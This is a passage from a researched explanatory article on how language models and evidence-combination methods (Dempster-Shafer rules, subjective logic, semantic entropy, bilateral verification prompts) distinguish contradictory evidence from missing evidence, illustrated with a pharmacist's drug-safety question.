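Small models that anyone can download did poorly on a more recent test. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) gave sixteen of them chains of rules with meaningless names. In a simplified example, the premises are that X0 is true, that each statement from X0 to X4 implies the next, and that X2 is false. The model must then choose whether X5 is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". Seven models tuned to answer directly almost never chose "Indeterminate", the expected answer, although none of the seven made a mistake on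 128-step chains that had no contradiction. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5% on the contradictory chains. The study included no leading commercial models, though *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) has tested six recent models, including GPT-5.2, on contradictory tax facts.

The direct models usually answered "True", and whether that is a mistake depends on the logic. In classical logic, both "True" and "False" follow from these premises. With Nelson's conditional, only "True" follows. With maximal consistent subsets, X5 follows only if we drop the line that contradicts X2, so a cautious reasoner would answer "Indeterminate". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises contradict each other. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model failed to detect the contradiction, but a model that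 answers only "True" still doesn't alert the user to it.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) describes cases in which GPT-4o was given the premises "A implies B", A and "not B", pointed out the inconsistency, and still concluded B. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56% of 800 questions with contradictory premises. The expected answer was always "False", because the benchmark's rule is to reject every query once the premises conflict, so a model could score points without detecting the contradiction.

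The correct answer to a contradiction thus differs across these three studies, so their percentages are not comparable. A user could learn that the premises conflict only from the answer "INCONSISTENT". "Indeterminate" is also the natural answer when the premises contain nothing relevant, and "False" suggests evidence against the claim.

Models also report contradictions that aren't there. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, used circular puzzles with exactly one solution. For example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. The only consistent solution makes A and B true and C false. The models could answer "TRUE", "FALSE", "INCONSISTENT" (too many constraints) or "UNDERDETERMINED" (too few). Four open models chose "INCONSISTENT" 31 percentage points more often for the circular puzzles than for nearly identical ones without the circle. Restating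 the puzzles as plain constraints removed most of these false alarms, but it also cut correct "INCONSISTENT" answers from 64% to 16% on puzzles that had no solution. The models seem to have reacted largely to the circular wording, so a high detection rate is hard to interpret unless the test also measures false alarms.

In *FlowEdit*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) required models to give something more useful than a warning, namely the answer under each maximal consistent subset of a problem's conditions, as in the table for the drug database. When told to list every alternative, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced exactly the right set of answers for 28% of problems, GPT-5 for 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 22%. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 47% after training on the task. The commercial models also did badly on problems with no conflict and a single answer, where Haiku scored between 11% and 32%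 depending on the subject. Some of the shortfall must therefore have a cause other than the conflicts, perhaps in the problems or the scoring.

A model can also use a program to check the logic. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) presents a small language model that translates problems for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. The model runs the check twice, once with the claim added to the premises and once with the claim's negation added instead.

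| Premises with the claim | Premises with its denial | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| possible | impossible | The claim follows |
| impossible | possible | The denial follows |
| possible | possible | The premises leave the claim open |
| impossible | impossible | The premises contradict themselves |

In one example with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, both checks returned "impossible". The model then tested the premises alone and correctly identified them as contradictory.

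The four outcomes resemble the four evidence states, but the fourth outcome applies to the premises as a whole. Z3 uses classical logic, so once the database contains both the trial and the case reports, even an unrelated question about the last train comes back "impossible" twice. To find out which claims the conflict affects, the software would also have to compute something like the maximal consistent subsets of the premises.

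## How does Dempster-Shafer theory measure conflict and ignorance?

A bilattice can record how strongly each claim is supported and opposed, but it gives little guidance on combining reports that are only partly reliable. Dempster-Shafer theory has rules for combining them. The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Few AI researchers used it until 1981, when three papers at a Vancouver conference recommended it for reasoning under uncertainty, as Shafer recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*.

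### Masses, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a *frame*, a list of possible answers of which exactly one is correct. For the pharmacist's question, the frame is {safe, unsafe}. A *mass function* m divides one unit of belief among sets of answers. Mass on {safe} supports only that answer. Mass on the whole frame favours neither answer and is called the ignorance mass. The empty set, which contains no answer, normally gets 0.

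*Uncertainty-aware quantum machine learning based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair puts a mass of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, while someone who knows nothing about it puts a mass of 1 on the set {heads, tails}. Intermediate sets, which contain several but not all of the possibilities, are useful too. For example, the hospital note in which a rash was attributed to drug C or drug D is represented by putting mass on {C, D} without dividing it between the two drugs.

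Two sums summarize the support for a set of answers A:

- *Belief*: Bel(A) = the sum of m(X) over every non-empty set X contained in A.
- *Plausibility*: Pl(A) = the sum of m(X) over every set X that has an answer in common with A.

Suppose the software assigns a mass of 0.8 to {safe} based on the trial and leaves the other 0.2 on the whole frame. Belief in "safe" is then 0.8, and its plausibility is 1, because the uncommitted 0.2 could still support it. For "unsafe", belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.2. Many users of the theory treat belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on an unknown probability.

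### Merging the trial with the case reports

Suppose the case reports are equally convincing, with a mass of 0.8 on {unsafe} and 0.2 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common.

| | Case reports: unsafe (0.8) | Case reports: whole frame (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial: safe (0.8)** | no common answer: 0.64 | safe: 0.16 |
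| **Trial: whole frame (0.2)** | unsafe: 0.16 | whole frame: 0.04 |

The 0.64 falls on the empty set. This is the *conflict mass*, K. If X is a set from the first source and Y a set from the second, the general formulas are:

- K = the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over every pair with no answer in common.
- Dempster's rule: m(A) = (the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over every pair whose common answers are exactly A) ÷ (1 − K).

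The division, called normalisation, discards K and scales up the other masses until they total 1. Here they total 0.36 before scaling, so each 0.16 becomes 0.444 and the 0.04 becomes 0.111. If K is 1, there is no other mass to scale up, so the rule gives no result.

*Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* (2013) contrasts this with Ronald Yager's 1987 rule, which moves all of K to the whole frame. Philippe Smets left K on the empty set, which is the usual practice in his version of the theory, the Transferable Belief Model, according to Pichon and Denœux's *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2010). Kempkes and colleagues also describe a disjunctive rule, which assigns each product to the union of the two sets. It suits cases where at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which.

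| Sources and rule | Safe | Unsafe | Whole frame | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and case reports, Dempster | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Trial and case reports, Yager | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Trial and case reports, Smets | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Trial and case reports, disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two sources that know nothing, any of these rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The disjunctive rule gives the pharmacist the same result for two strong, contradictory documents as for two blank ones. Yager's rule gives nearly the same result in both cases. If she sees only an ignorance mass of 0.68, she may start looking for more documents when she should compare the two she has.

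Dempster's result is easy to tell from total ignorance, but not from evidence that is mixed without being in conflict. For example, merging one study that has masses of 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111 with a leaflet that doesn't mention the combination gives the same three numbers, with K at 0. Stronger contradictions make the results of both Dempster's rule and Yager's rule more misleading. If each source commits 0.99 instead of 0.8, Dempster's rule gives 0.497, 0.497 and 0.005, which looks like strong evidence that the two possibilities are equally likely. Yager's rule puts 0.98 on the whole frame, which looks like an almost complete lack of evidence. K is 0.98 in both cases, so software that reports K next to the merged masses can still warn the pharmacist.

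Smets's rule automatically includes K in its result, but a later step can remove it. When a decision is needed, his method converts the masses into a probability for each answer by sharing the whole-frame mass equally among the answers and dividing each total by 1 − K. For the drug combination this gives (0.16 + 0.02) ÷ 0.36, or 0.5, and combining two sources with no information also gives 0.5. Martin (2019) objects in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that the conversion hides the conflict.

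Another drawback of Yager's rule is that the result depends on the order of merging. Suppose a second, independent trial also puts 0.8 on "safe". If the software merges the first trial with the case reports and then adds the second trial, belief in "safe" is 0.704. If it merges the two trials first, belief in "safe" is 0.192. In the first order, the rule has already turned the conflict into ignorance before the second trial is added, so little of the remaining mass contradicts that trial. *INFOGATHERER*, which applies Yager's rule to retrieved text, avoids this by multiplying all the masses together before it moves K.

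### How well K measures conflict

Martin points out that merging two identical mass functions usually gives a K above 0. Suppose two large studies both find that half of all patients tolerate the combination, so each assigns 0.5 to "safe" and 0.5 to "unsafe" for the next patient. K is then 0.5, although the studies agree perfectly.

An alternative is to measure the distance between the two mass functions, which is 0 when they are identical. But by the distance measure that Martin considers most appropriate, the trial is 0.57 away from a source that provides no evidence. Software using this measure would report a conflict between the two, whereas K is correctly 0.

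Martin therefore multiplies the distance by a second factor, which is 0 when all the sets with mass in one source fit inside those in the other. He gives a strict and a lenient test for this. For the trial and the case reports, the strict test gives a conflict of 0.4. The lenient test gives 0 because each source has some mass on the whole frame, which contains every set. K, at 0.64, is the more useful warning here, as long as the software also checks whether each source was already divided.

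K also depends on whether the sources are independent. Dempster's rule requires them to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", in the words of Shafer's 1976 book. If the software counts a press release about the trial as a second trial, combining the two gives 0.96 for "safe". Adding the case reports then gives 0.828 for "safe" and 0.138 for "unsafe", when the two figures should be equal. Critics complained that Shafer offered only intuition for judging independence, and he replied that Bayesian updating needs the same kind of judgement. He also suggested regrouping dependent items into independent ones, which here would mean treating the press release and the trial as one source.

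### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh challenged normalisation in a 1979 memo. In Dezert, Tchamova and Han's version of his example, from *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on a tumour. The other puts 0.9 on concussion and 0.1 on a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, with a combined mass of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the conflict K is 0.99. Normalisation divides 0.01 by 1 − 0.99, which gives a belief of 1 in the tumour, though both doctors thought it unlikely.

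*An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that any small positive masses lead to the same certainty. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, for instance, reaches it with 0.99 and 0.01. The other rules give very different answers. Most of the figures below are from *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule*, and those in the last row are from Dezert and colleagues.

| Rule | What it does with K | Result |
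|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Leaves it on the empty set | Tumour 0.01, empty set 0.99 |
| Yager | Moves it to the whole frame | Tumour 0.01, whole frame 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | Gives each clash to the pair of answers involved | Meningitis or concussion 0.81, tumour or meningitis 0.09, tumour or concussion 0.09, tumour 0.01 |
| PCR6 | Divides each clash between its two answers, in proportion to their masses | Meningitis 0.486, concussion 0.486, tumour 0.028 |

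Dubois and Prade's rule is the most informative for the doctors because it shows which diagnoses they disagree about. It can't do this for the drug combination because there are only two possible answers, so the disputed pair is the whole frame and the result is the same as Yager's.

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the question with an electronic circuit. They represented each doctor as a branch feeding three lamps, with currents in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps each carried about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp about 10%. They concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But the circuit was bound to produce an average because currents that meet in a wire add up, so its result is no reason to think that evidence should be averaged.

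### What the defenders reply

The usual defence is that the doctors' numbers overstate what they know. The first doctor rules out concussion completely by assigning it 0, and the second does the same with meningitis. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2023) note in *Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence* that the conclusion "tumour" may be perfectly justified if each doctor is an expert on the disease they rule out. If both exclusions are certain, tumour is the only diagnosis left.

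Most doctors are less certain than that, and *discounting* lets the software account for their uncertainty. It multiplies a source's masses by the source's reliability and moves the remainder to the whole frame. With a reliability of 0.9 for both doctors, Dempster's rule gives 0.41 to meningitis, 0.41 to concussion, 0.13 to the tumour and 0.05 to the whole frame. This is a sensible result, but it requires an estimate of each doctor's reliability. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting as an ad hoc repair made once the result looks wrong. When no track record is available, Martin proposes estimating each source's reliability from how much it conflicts with the others. This can expose an outlier among several sources, but it can't show which of two sources is at fault.

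R Project reports a related defence by Rolf Haenni, who argued in 2005 that the fault lay in how Zadeh modelled the situation. In R Project's own remodelling, the first doctor considered only meningitis and tumour, the second considered only concussion and tumour, and at least one of them is right. With masses of 0.99 and 0.01, "meningitis or concussion" then receives 0.98. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example instead of Zadeh's. That is true but a weak objection, because Haenni's point is that the original numbers misdescribe what such doctors know.

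Smets had a different explanation, which *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) also describes. The frame may be incomplete, and mass on the empty set then suggests that the patient has a disease not on the list. This is reasonable for a diagnosis but makes no sense for the drug combination, which must be either safe or unsafe under a fixed definition of "safe". The same K can therefore result from a disagreement or a missing answer, and somebody has to decide which. Adding "some other disease" to the list doesn't change Dempster's result unless both doctors assign some mass to sets that include it.

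Some defenders also blame dependence for the result in Zadeh's example, since the two doctors may have read the same scan. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalizes Dempster's rule by replacing the products with any joint assignment that fits both sources' masses. For the trial and the case reports, K can then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Dependence matters a lot here, because normalisation gives each answer a mass of 0.5 with no ignorance when K is 0.6, but gives total ignorance when K is 0.8. Dependence cannot explain Zadeh's example, though, because the only compatible pair of diagnoses is tumour with tumour. Normalisation therefore gives the tumour a mass of 1 whatever the dependence, unless K is 1 and the rule gives no result.

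Zadeh drew a stricter conclusion. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recast the theory in terms of database tables, and *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) uses such a table to decide when sources may be merged. In a table with 100 rows and one column for each source, the trial's column has 80 entries of "safe" and 20 of "safe or unsafe", and the column for the case reports has 80 of "unsafe" and 20 of "safe or unsafe". However we match up the entries, at least 60 rows will contain a contradiction. Zadeh and Ralescu allow a merger only if some arrangement has no contradictions, so they would not merge these two sources. That avoids a misleading total, though the pharmacist would still need to see both documents.

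### Making room for contradiction in the frame

All these rules must handle K because the frame has no element that represents a claim with evidence on both sides. Bílková and colleagues add one by using Belnap's four values. Their frame lists the possible states of the information about a claim instead of the possible answers to the question. A source that supports "safe" puts its mass on {T, B}, meaning the claim is told true and may also be told false. A source that denies it puts its mass on {F, B}.

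These two sets have B in common, so Dempster's rule has nothing to discard when it merges the trial with the case reports:

| Mass | States | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | B | Sources both support and deny that the combination is safe |
| 0.16 | T or B | At least one source supports it |
| 0.16 | F or B | At least one source denies it |
| 0.04 | T, F, B or N | Nothing is settled |

The mass that was K is now on B. The belief that the claim has support is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, and the belief that its denial has support is also 0.8. Both sources keep their full strength, whereas Dempster's rule on the ordinary frame reduced each to 0.444.

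The method also shows which claims are in conflict. When Bílková and colleagues apply it to Zadeh's doctors, support is 0.9 for meningitis, 0.9 for concussion and 0.19 for the tumour. The mass on contradiction is 0.9 for both meningitis and concussion but 0.18 for the tumour, while the ordinary K is a single value of 0.99 for the whole case.

A source with no evidence can put its mass on N, reporting that there is no information about the claim, or on all four states, reporting nothing. If it puts its mass on N, Dempster's rule treats the report as incompatible with another source's T, because {N} and {T} share no states. One doctor's "I found nothing on meningitis" would then contradict another's "it is meningitis".

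Bílková and colleagues therefore propose a second rule. Where two sets overlap, it keeps the overlap. Otherwise it moves up Belnap's information order, so that T with N gives T and T with F gives B. Like Yager's rule, its result can depend on the order of merging. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, a longer paper by Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, provides complete proof systems for reasoning with such beliefs, which let a program derive further conclusions from the masses without the risk of explosion.

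### Vacuity and dissonance

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed from the same ideas, usually works with masses on single answers and on the whole frame. It calls the ignorance mass *vacuity*. Software can calculate it by counting evidence. If answer i has rᵢ pieces of evidence in its favour, R is the total for all answers, and W is a fixed starting weight, then:

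- belief in answer i: bᵢ = rᵢ ÷ (R + W)
- vacuity: u = W ÷ (R + W)

If W is 2 and a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, belief is 0.49 for each side and vacuity is 0.02. For an untossed coin, vacuity is 1.

Jøsang and colleagues later added *dissonance*, which is high when large beliefs in different answers are close in size. The balance between answers i and j is 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| ÷ (bᵢ + bⱼ), or 0 if either belief is 0. For each answer, the measure averages its balance with the other answers, weighted by their beliefs, and multiplies that average by the answer's own belief. Dissonance is the sum of these products. With only two answers, dissonance equals twice the smaller belief.

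| Case | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and case reports, merged by Dempster's rule | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Trial and case reports, merged by Yager's rule | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Two sources that know nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Zadeh's two doctors, merged by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 |

Vacuity and dissonance together distinguish the pharmacist's conflict from total ignorance. However, dissonance measures how evenly the merged evidence is divided, whatever the reason. It is higher for the tossed coin, where no sources disagree, than for the trial and the case reports. For Zadeh's doctors it is 0, because normalisation has removed their disagreement. A designer who wants to know whether sources conflict should therefore compare them before merging.

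### Networks that learn to report ignorance

Evidential deep learning, which Murat Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds this arithmetic into a neural network. An ordinary image classifier ends with a step called softmax, which makes the scores for all the labels add up to 1, even for a photograph unlike anything in the training data. An evidential network instead produces an amount of evidence for each label, and the formulas above convert these amounts into beliefs and vacuity. With ten labels and W set to 10, 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the others give "cat" a belief of 0.9 and leave a vacuity of 0.1. If there is no evidence for any label, the vacuity is 1.

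Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in 2022 that the usual method of training an evidential network does not teach it to report its ignorance accurately. Each training photograph has a label such as "cat", which contains no information about how much a reasonable observer would know. If the training score depends only on the final probabilities, many levels of vacuity score equally well. Other scores are best when vacuity is 0, so developers add a penalty to keep it from falling that far, and the reported level then partly reflects the strength of the penalty. As a result, vacuity may stay above 0 even with unlimited data, when real ignorance should disappear. Evidential networks can still be useful for ranking inputs from familiar to strange, but a vacuity of 0.3 does not reliably mean that 30% of the evidence is missing.

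*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (Sulc, October 2026) describes an evidential network that merges several mass functions by Yager's rule. Three output units, called heads, each produce a mass function from the same internal features of an image. Sulc's main argument for Yager's rule concerns training, in which a network learns by following slopes that measure how its output changes with its parameters. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − K, so the slopes become very large as K approaches 1. In Sulc's calculation, the largest slope under Dempster's rule rises from 1.33 at a K of 0.25 to about 4,999 at a K of 0.9998, while under Yager's rule it stays at 1.

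Sulc tested the network on 10,000 images, each labelled by 50 people. Average vacuity rose from 0.008 for the images with the most human agreement to 0.043 for those with the least, although the training data contained no record of human disagreement. A version that used Dempster's rule ranked the images almost as well, but its vacuity rose only from 0.002 to 0.005. These results come from a single training run.

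They also show a drawback of turning conflict into ignorance. Sulc interprets vacuity as a lack of evidence, but attributes its rise on ambiguous images to disagreement among the heads. Yager's rule adds that disagreement to the ignorance mass, so an image that looks half like a cat and half like a dog gets the "I do not know" signal because it contains evidence for both.

The Yager version did worse on images of kinds absent from the training data, where evidence is lacking. It scored 0.860 at telling these images from familiar ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Dempster version, with a safeguard to keep its slopes under control, scored 0.912, and a standard evidential network scored 0.895.

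Sulc notes that after any single merger, the vacuity is the sum of the ignorance both sources share and the conflict K, and a user can read the two terms separately. This is harder with three heads, because the K from the first merger is already part of the ignorance mass when the third head's evidence arrives. The network would have to store K at each step to show how much of the final figure came from conflict. The heads are also far from independent, because they use the same features. When Sulc corrupted the input to one head, the network's learned reliability for that head stayed above 0.999, so the discount had almost no effect.

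## Can a model's confidence or answers show which state it is in?

Sulc's network is designed to output an ignorance mass, but an ordinary language model produces only text and the probabilities behind it. Suppose the pharmacist asks a chatbot about drugs A and B without giving it any documents. The model may have learned contradictory claims about the pair in training, or nothing at all, and she has to work out which from its output alone.

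### Three ways to score confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Averaging H over an answer gives a single score, but the score depends on phrasing as well as content. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may look uncertain merely because it could write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital".

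Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes these numbers as unreliable because they often don't match the model's accuracy.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning. The software asks the same question several times with some randomness in the wording, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes

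H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the weight of group k. In the version that Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out, each answer counts in proportion to its probability. If all the answers are equally probable, pₖ is simply the share of answers in the group.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine of one, one of another | 0.325 |
| Five of one, five of another | 0.693 |
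| Two each of five answers | 1.609 |
| Ten different answers | 2.303 |

If the chatbot answers "safe" five times and "unsafe" five times, the entropy score is 0.693, the highest possible with two answers. Contradictory training and guessing can both produce this split. More samples won't help tell them apart, because the chatbot may keep splitting its answers evenly in either case.

The score is more useful when a question has many possible answers to guess from. Suppose the pharmacist asks what year drug A won approval. A model that has learned two rival dates will probably alternate between them and score about 0.693, while a model that has learned none may give ten different years and score 2.303. This works only if the guesses vary, and Ma and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answer every time, which gives an entropy of 0. In some datasets, the answer was wrong for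 nearly half of the questions that a model answered the same way every time.

Their alternative, Semantic Energy, uses logits, the raw scores that the softmax step turns into probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the overall size of the scores, which may indicate how much relevant training the model has had. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, scoring 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Semantic Energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67 across two models and two datasets, so it may detect some cases where a model lacks knowledge but keeps giving the same answer. But Ma and colleagues tested only whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, so its behaviour on claims with contradictory evidence is unknown.

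### Why the aleatoric/epistemic split doesn't help

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input, and improving the model cannot remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more training might reduce. This distinction differs from the one between conflict and ignorance, though the two are easy to confuse.

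Hou and colleagues adapted the split to language models in 2024. Their software writes several clarifications of a question, collects answers to each, and uses the identity

total entropy = average entropy within each clarification + mutual information between answer and clarification.

The mutual information shows how much the answer depends on the reading of the question, so it counts as aleatoric. The average entropy within each reading is what remains once the question is clear, so it counts as epistemic. Walha and colleagues illustrate the split with "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players. (Their own method keeps the division but measures the similarity of answers by degree instead of sorting them into groups.)

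Suppose a model always gives one answer for teams and another for players, and the two readings are equally likely. Its total entropy is the same as for the drug question, but the parts that make up that total differ.

| Case | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball question with two readings | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Drug question, contradictory claims in training | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
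| Drug question, nothing in training | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The drug question has only one reading, so the model still answers "safe" half the time after the question is clarified. The method identifies the ambiguous question, but it classifies uncertainty from both conflicting and absent evidence as "epistemic".

An older version of the split replaces the clarifications with an ensemble of separately trained models and counts disagreement among them as epistemic uncertainty. In principle, this could better separate contradictory evidence from absent evidence. If every model learns from the same contradictory reports to answer "safe" half the time, the models agree on the probabilities, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If models with no relevant training each favor a different answer, it counts as epistemic. Contradictory reports would still look the same as a fair coin toss, though,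 and Walha and colleagues consider such ensembles computationally infeasible for large language models.

### Asking whether a claim can be verified and refuted

These methods all start from a single question, while *bilateral evaluation* uses one question about whether the model can verify a claim and another about whether it can refute it. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) extend work they first presented in 2025. They give a language model a question and a proposed answer, and require it to end its response to each prompt with one of two fixed phrases.

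| Verification prompt | Refutation prompt | Evidence state |
|---|---|---|
| VERIFIED | CANNOT REFUTE | T |
| CANNOT VERIFY | REFUTED | F |
| VERIFIED | REFUTED | B |
| CANNOT VERIFY | CANNOT REFUTE | N |

The software runs each prompt three times and takes the majority result. The two majority results work like the two marks Belnap's computer keeps for each claim, with the language model as the only informant.

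Allen and colleagues tested the method on 400 items from GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In each set, half the proposed answers were right and half were wrong. The judges were three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and a smaller model from each family. Each model used three styles of prompt: a short one, one with step-by-step instructions, and one that added worked examples. For comparison, the models also judged every item with a single prompt that allowed only TRUE or FALSE.

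The researchers counted T and F as verdicts, and B and N as abstentions. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over right and wrong answers.

| Items and judges | F1 with two prompts | F1 with one prompt | Items with a verdict from two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.699 | 0.633 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.608 | 0.559 | 50% |
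| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.736 | 0.657 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.624 | 0.570 | 50% |

Bilateral evaluation, which uses two prompts, raised F1 by an average of 0.062 but reached a verdict on only about 54% of items. The comparison favours it because its F1 covers only those items, while the single prompt was scored on all 400, and most methods score higher when they can skip the harder half. A fairer test would let the single-prompt judge skip equally many items, using semantic entropy or another confidence score to choose them. Bilateral evaluation also used about twice as many tokens and took two and a half to three times as long.

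The abstentions matter more for the pharmacist because the method should separate conflict from ignorance in these cases. The results for each state, averaged over all combinations of model and prompt style, were as follows.

| Items | T | F | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26% | 34% | 33% | 6% |
| SimpleQA | 28% | 27% | 28% | 17% |

(These averages come from the study's detailed results. Its summary differs in places, and gives 20% instead of 7% for N with the smaller models on GPQA.)

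A perfect judge would return T for half the items and F for the rest. About three in ten items came out as "both", even though strong evidence on both sides should be rare because every question in these benchmarks has one accepted answer.

### Differences between model families

With the step-by-step prompts on SimpleQA, the two GPT models returned "both" for 59.0% of items and "neither" for 0.1%. The two Claude models returned "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. Allen and colleagues interpret this as a difference in character, with GPT models prone to contradiction and Claude models more likely to withhold judgment. The Llama models were closer to the GPT models, returning "both" for 52.9% of items. The detailed results make a fixed trait seem less likely.

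| Items and prompt style | GPT: both | GPT: neither | Claude: both | Claude: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, step-by-step | 59.0% | 0.1% | 19.6% | 30.4% |
| SimpleQA, short | 10.2% | 17.0% | 4.4% | 47.6% |
| GPQA, step-by-step | 52.9% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 4.0% |
| GPQA, short | 12.7% | 17.5% | 15.6% | 8.1% |

On GPQA, the model families hardly differ under the step-by-step prompts. On SimpleQA, the Claude models return "neither" more often under both prompt styles, which may reflect real caution about obscure facts. But the GPT models' abstentions shift from a large majority of "both" to a majority of "neither" when the prompt style changes.

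The comparisons between topics are even weaker. Allen and colleagues report the most "both" results for video games (63.6%) and the fewest for history (35.7%). The published proportions are multiples of one eleventh for video games and one fourteenth for history, so these categories probably contained only 11 and 14 questions.

### A reasoner that consults a language model

Allen and colleagues also built a working Belnap computer, in which a paraconsistent reasoner asks GPT-4o about each conclusion it draws. They gave it 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, and deliberately made some of the rules false. One false rule was that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner combined this rule with the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and inferred that Valium is not addictive. GPT-4o could refute this conclusion but not verify it, so the reasoner recorded a conflict.

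The reasoner derived 712 new statements and found 92 conflicts, including 25 opioids classed as non-addictive and 11 beta-blockers classed as safe in asthma. It used Richard Angell's paraconsistent logic, so the false conclusion about Valium did not spread to unrelated drugs. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

The 92 conflicts are evidence that a language model can find planted errors in a database, though the study does not report how many it missed. They are weaker evidence that bilateral evaluation detects contradictions within a model's own knowledge. In the published examples, GPT-4o's verdict was simply F, and the contradiction was between GPT-4o and the false rule. An ordinary TRUE/FALSE prompt would probably have found the same errors.

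The "sound and complete" in the paper's title refers only to the logic. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic still works correctly when a language model supplies the values of simple claims. Their software stores the model's first result for each claim so that the value cannot change halfway through a proof, but the stored value may still be wrong.

### Knowledge or compliance?

A "both" result could mean that the model has learned evidence on each side, or that it follows whatever instructions each prompt contains. The step-by-step prompts make the second explanation likely, because a model that follows them closely will return "both" for almost anything. The verification prompt includes the instruction "Your goal is not to find fault", while the refutation prompt calls for "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect".

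GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on the prompt's wording. On the same 400 SimpleQA items, it returned "both" for 5.8% and "neither" for 20.2% with the short prompts, but 56.0% and 0.0% with the step-by-step ones, even though its stored knowledge was identical. With longer reasoning, the model may recall facts that it misses in a short answer, but on questions with one accepted answer, those facts should not so often both verify and refute the same answer.

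A general habit of agreeing would have the same effect. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this habit by asking five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and the same question with "disagree". Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" whichever way the question is worded, which would produce "neither" instead of "both".

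But the published counts suggest that some models often answered "yes" to both the "agree" and "disagree" forms of a question. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 1,289 "agree" questions and 3,125 "disagree" questions. That makes 4,414 yeses across 3,394 pairs of questions, so the model must have answered "yes" to both forms at least 1,020 times, or in 30% of cases. For three other models, the minimum is between 20% and 28%. Braun missed this by using the wrong baseline for the "disagree" form. Answering "no, I don't disagree" accepts the claim, but Braun compared those answers with neutral answers that reject it.

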